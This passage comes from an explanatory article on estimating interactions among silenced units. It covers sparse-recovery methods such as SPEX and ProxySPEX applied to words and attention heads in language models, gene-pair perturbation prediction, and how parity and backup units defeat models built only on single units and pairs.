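If only single units and pairs matter, a circuit of 20 units has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 terms to estimate instead of 1,048,576. The worm's 302 neurons have 45,754. Ordinary regression needs at least one test per term, which for the worm is as many tests as trying the intact system, every single silencing and every pair once. Fewer tests can be enough only if most of the terms are zero or negligible.

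Each random combination provides some evidence about every term. Suppose an experimenter tests 10,000 random combinations of 20 units, about 1% of the total, and the responses have a standard deviation of 1. For a term that is zero, the signed average will typically be about 0.01 away from zero. Among a million such terms, the largest error will be about five times that, or 0.05, so a term of 0.2 stands out clearly. With 302 units there are 8 × 10^90 terms, but the largest error is only about 20 times the typical one. Keeping the largest error at 0.05 therefore takes roughly 16 times as many tests.

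The number of tests therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate terms. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) presents a method that recovers K non-zero terms out of N from about

K × log₂(N/K)

measurements, times a constant. For ten terms among 20 units, that is 167 before the constant. The guarantee assumes that the non-zero terms are in random positions and that K is small compared with N.

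Noise makes recovery more expensive. In *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026), finding s terms among n units takes about s × n exact measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors. With noise of size σ it takes about

σ² × n × s² / ε²

measurements, where ε is the largest error allowed in the prediction for any combination. This result requires s to be no larger than about n. With 20 units, ten terms and ε equal to σ, the formula gives 2,000 instead of 200, again before constants.

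Analyzing even a small number of tests can require an impossible amount of computing. The method behind the noisy result estimates every term and discards the small ones, which is feasible for a million terms but not for 8 × 10^90. SPEX avoids listing the terms by using a code to choose which combinations to test.

#### How SPEX finds the terms

SPEX first ties units together so that there are only 256 combinations to test, which merges terms into sums. If B and C are always silenced together, for example, their signs are always equal, so the experimenter can measure only the sum of their two terms. When few terms matter, most of these sums contain at most one large term.

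To find which units that term involves, SPEX repeats the 256 combinations with some units switched to the opposite state. The term changes sign only if it contains an odd number of the switched units. Switching one unit at a time would identify them, but would take 1,000 repeats for 1,000 units. Kang and colleagues instead switch groups of units, using patterns from an error-correcting code of the kind that protects digital messages from noise. For up to about 2,000 units, 55 patterns are enough to identify a term with up to about five units.

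They do all this with three different ways of tying the units together, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, including the original combinations. With 20 units the design takes 21,504 runs, about 2% of all combinations. With ten units it would take 16,128 runs, far more than the 1,024 needed to test every combination.

### Hiding words from a language model

Kang and colleagues used SPEX on the inputs of language models, hiding words or sentences instead of silencing internal parts. One model classified film reviews as positive or not. Another answered questions about paragraphs or Wikipedia articles, and the researchers measured the probability it still gave to its original answer. For each text, they fitted the terms and then predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random combinations of hidden words or sentences. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and the last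 column gives the best result among methods that score each word or sentence separately.

| Text | Hidden units | Average number of terms | R² with SPEX | R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Paragraphs | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
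| Wikipedia articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Including interactions improved the predictions in every row, but for long texts much of the variation remained unexplained. For articles with 32 to 63 sentences, a regression on all single sentences and pairs did slightly better than SPEX (0.59 against 0.57). The coded design is most useful when there are too many pairs or triples to list. In one example with 128 sentences, and therefore 341,376 possible triples, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction involved the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

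Each set of terms describes one text, so a new text needs thousands of new runs. The new combinations used for testing were also much like those used for fitting, because nearly every random combination for a 1,000-word text hides between 450 and 550 words. A good R² therefore shows that the terms predict the model's output when about half the words are hidden, but they may not predict it when only two are.

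#### Fewer runs if interactions build on one another

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that if B, C and D interact, smaller sets such as B with C usually matter too. In reviews and captioned images, they removed one unit at a time from each of the largest terms, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest terms.

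ProxySPEX hides random sets of words and fits decision trees to the model's outputs. Each tree branches on one word at a time, such as on whether "never" is hidden and then on whether "fails" is. Each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. ProxySPEX then extracts the interactions from the finished trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) runs, which for 300 words is roughly 5,000 to 20,000. They took this scaling from sparse recovery theory as a rule of thumb and did not prove that this many runs is enough here. On new combinations, their predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those of a model without interactions. But trees did poorly on an artificial response made of ten five-way interactions and no terms involving fewer units, because splitting on any single unit helped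 little.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, developed a successor that had lower error across 54 datasets. It also uses trees, and can estimate what the trees got wrong from the same tests. For interactions of order k among n units, their bound on the variance of this correction grows as

n^(k−1) / m

where m is the number of tests. With 100 units and 10,000 tests, this factor is 0.01 for pairs, 1 for triples and 100 for sets of four. They therefore recommend the correction mainly for systems with fewer than 30 units. High-order interactions remain expensive to estimate accurately, even with the better method.

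Direct evidence that few interactions matter also comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), in which the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced language models' outputs on every combination of hidden inputs. But if the share stayed at 3%, the number of these interactions would double with every added unit, from 31 for ten units to about 31,000 for twenty.

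### Silencing attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and they studied three layers at a time, or 96 heads. They set the outputs of randomly selected heads to zero, scaled up the rest to compensate, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.

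For each group of layers, they tested 5,000 of the 8 × 10^28 possible combinations, which took about two and a half hours. They then used the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on 111 other questions. It was more accurate than models chosen by a method without interactions or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections. The interactions were therefore useful for choosing heads, but this test didn't measure how well the fitted terms predict new combinations, which Kang and colleagues did measure with words.

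In the first three layers, heads contributed mostly independently. Interactions mattered more in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. This pattern comes from models with about half the heads in three layers missing, so it may not describe the intact model. Setting heads to zero also removes any constant they supply, as with Yavuz's capital-city neurons. Butler and colleagues studied three neighbouring layers at a time, so they could not detect an interaction between, say, a head in layer 2 and one in layer 30.

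Larger units early in a model can interact strongly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured every pair among the first four perceptrons in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year. The measure is the one used for B and C in the three-unit circuit, the joint loss minus the two single losses. If two perceptrons work as a chain, silencing either or both might lower the readout by 2, which gives 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. If they are partial backups, silencing either might lower it by 0.5 and silencing both by 3, which gives 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +2. Four of the six pairs had negative values, and the other two were positive because the third perceptron partly compensated for the second and the fourth. All six pairs interacted, so few interactions among a model's heads on one task do not guarantee few among its perceptrons on another.

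### Pairs of genes

Biologists have tested combinations of genes in living cells on a much larger scale than combinations of neurons. With Perturb-seq, they mix cells with different genetic changes in one pool, which saves running a separate experiment for each change. They then measure the activity of all the genes in each cell, which gives thousands of readouts per cell. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used two such screens, with 1,092 and 1,543 single-gene perturbations and more than 170,000 cells each.

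In the best-known dataset on pairs, Norman and colleagues increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs, out of 4,950 possible pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used it to compare seven deep-learning models with an additive prediction:

prediction for A and B = result for A + result for B − result for unperturbed cells

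The results are on a logarithmic scale. The seven deep models learned from all the single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. All seven had larger errors than the additive prediction, which used no pairs.

This is partly because large interactions were uncommon. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. The additive prediction misses all of these by definition but still does well on average. The deep models did not find them reliably either, doing no better than a baseline that always predicts the activity of unperturbed cells.

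Other comparisons are more favourable to deep learning. In *PerturBench* (2024), some deep models beat a linear one on the same dataset after training on all single perturbations and 30% of the pairs, though the linear model remained strong. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common measures can give high scores to uninformative average predictions. This is a serious problem for tests on single genes, where a baseline may give the same prediction for every gene, but less of a problem for the additive baseline, whose prediction changes from pair to pair.

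*In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on many experiments with different perturbations, readouts and cell types. The model predicted the effects of unseen perturbations better than GEARS and one other model from the 2025 comparison. It cannot make predictions for cell types or experimental settings missing from its training data.

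A newer model, *OCCAM* (2026), did beat the sum of single effects on 111 new pairs. Its correlation was higher by 0.013 for pairs whose effects nearly added up and by 0.026 for pairs whose effects did not. The larger gain for the less additive pairs suggests that it learned something about interactions, but both gains are small. All these tests on Norman's data cover only pairs, so they can't show whether three genes would interact in a way that doesn't appear in any pair.

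### When every unit flips the output

Suppose the output is 1 when an even number of units are silent and 0 when an odd number are. Changing the state of any unit then always flips the output. This rule is called *parity*, and its expansion is very short:

f(S) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (−1)^|S|

For 20 units, only two of the 1,048,576 terms are non-zero: the constant and the term for all 20 units together. Yet fitting a model with only single-unit and pair terms to random combinations doesn't help it predict the output. The output is 1 in half of the combinations where B is silent and half of those where B is active. The same is true for every state of any two units, or of any 19, so even a model with all the terms up to order 19 can do no better than predict 1/2 every time.

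Neither method for language models would find this rule. ProxySPEX's trees have no useful first split, because no single unit changes the average output. SPEX can search for terms made of any combination of units, but its code is set up for about five units per term.

If a circuit computes parity, so that its output depends on whether the number of active units is odd or even, the results of sampling random combinations would look like noise. The experimenter can rule out noise by repeating one combination several times, because parity gives the same output every time. Silencing one unit in the intact system would also help, since this always changes the output. But an experimenter who only silenced units one at a time would conclude that every unit is necessary, and would not expect the behaviour to return when a second unit is silenced.

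*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes conditions under which a network provably has few important interactions. They require that the network not rely on interactions of extremely high order, which excludes parity among many units, and they limit how its average output changes as more of the input is hidden. These conditions concern hidden inputs, so using them for silenced neurons or heads requires showing that they hold there too.

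### Testing on larger combinations

A model of single units and pairs fails on parity as soon as the experimenter tests it on new random combinations. Other errors appear only when the test combinations are larger than the ones used to fit the model. Suppose three of 20 units are backups for one another, and the behaviour stops only when all three are silent. Silencing any single unit or any of the 190 pairs leaves the behaviour intact, so a model fitted to those results predicts that no triple will stop it, and only a test that silences all three backups together would reveal the error.

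But there are 1,140 triples, and 100 chosen at random have only about a 9% chance of including that one. If the model passes all 100 tests, the experimenter can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 3% of triples, which could still be 34 of them. Even passing all 1,140 tests would not rule out four units that back one another up.

Silencing a random combination of about half the units in each test would find the three backups quickly, since all three would be silent in about one test out of eight. Ten backups would all be silent in only about one test out of 1,024. Random combinations can also miss what happens near the intact state. If a system of 1,000 units works differently once more than 400 are silent, nearly every random test will show only how it works above that threshold. A model could predict these tests correctly and still be wrong about the intact system. The experimenter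 can check for this by testing the model on held-out combinations with very different numbers of silent units, such as 10, 100 and 900.

It is also a stronger test of an interaction to use a different kind of intervention from the one that found it than to repeat the same kind. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, describe a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people, so there is no need to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8% of the time. SPEX attributed the mistake mainly to a four-way interaction between the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing "trolley" alone with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words almost eliminated the mistake. Since SPEX had only hidden words, the effect of replacing them is good evidence for the interaction in that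 prompt and model. Llama 3.2 3B made the same mistake about as often, but Kang and colleagues found that other words were responsible, including "you", "haven't" and "yet", which interacted with each other.
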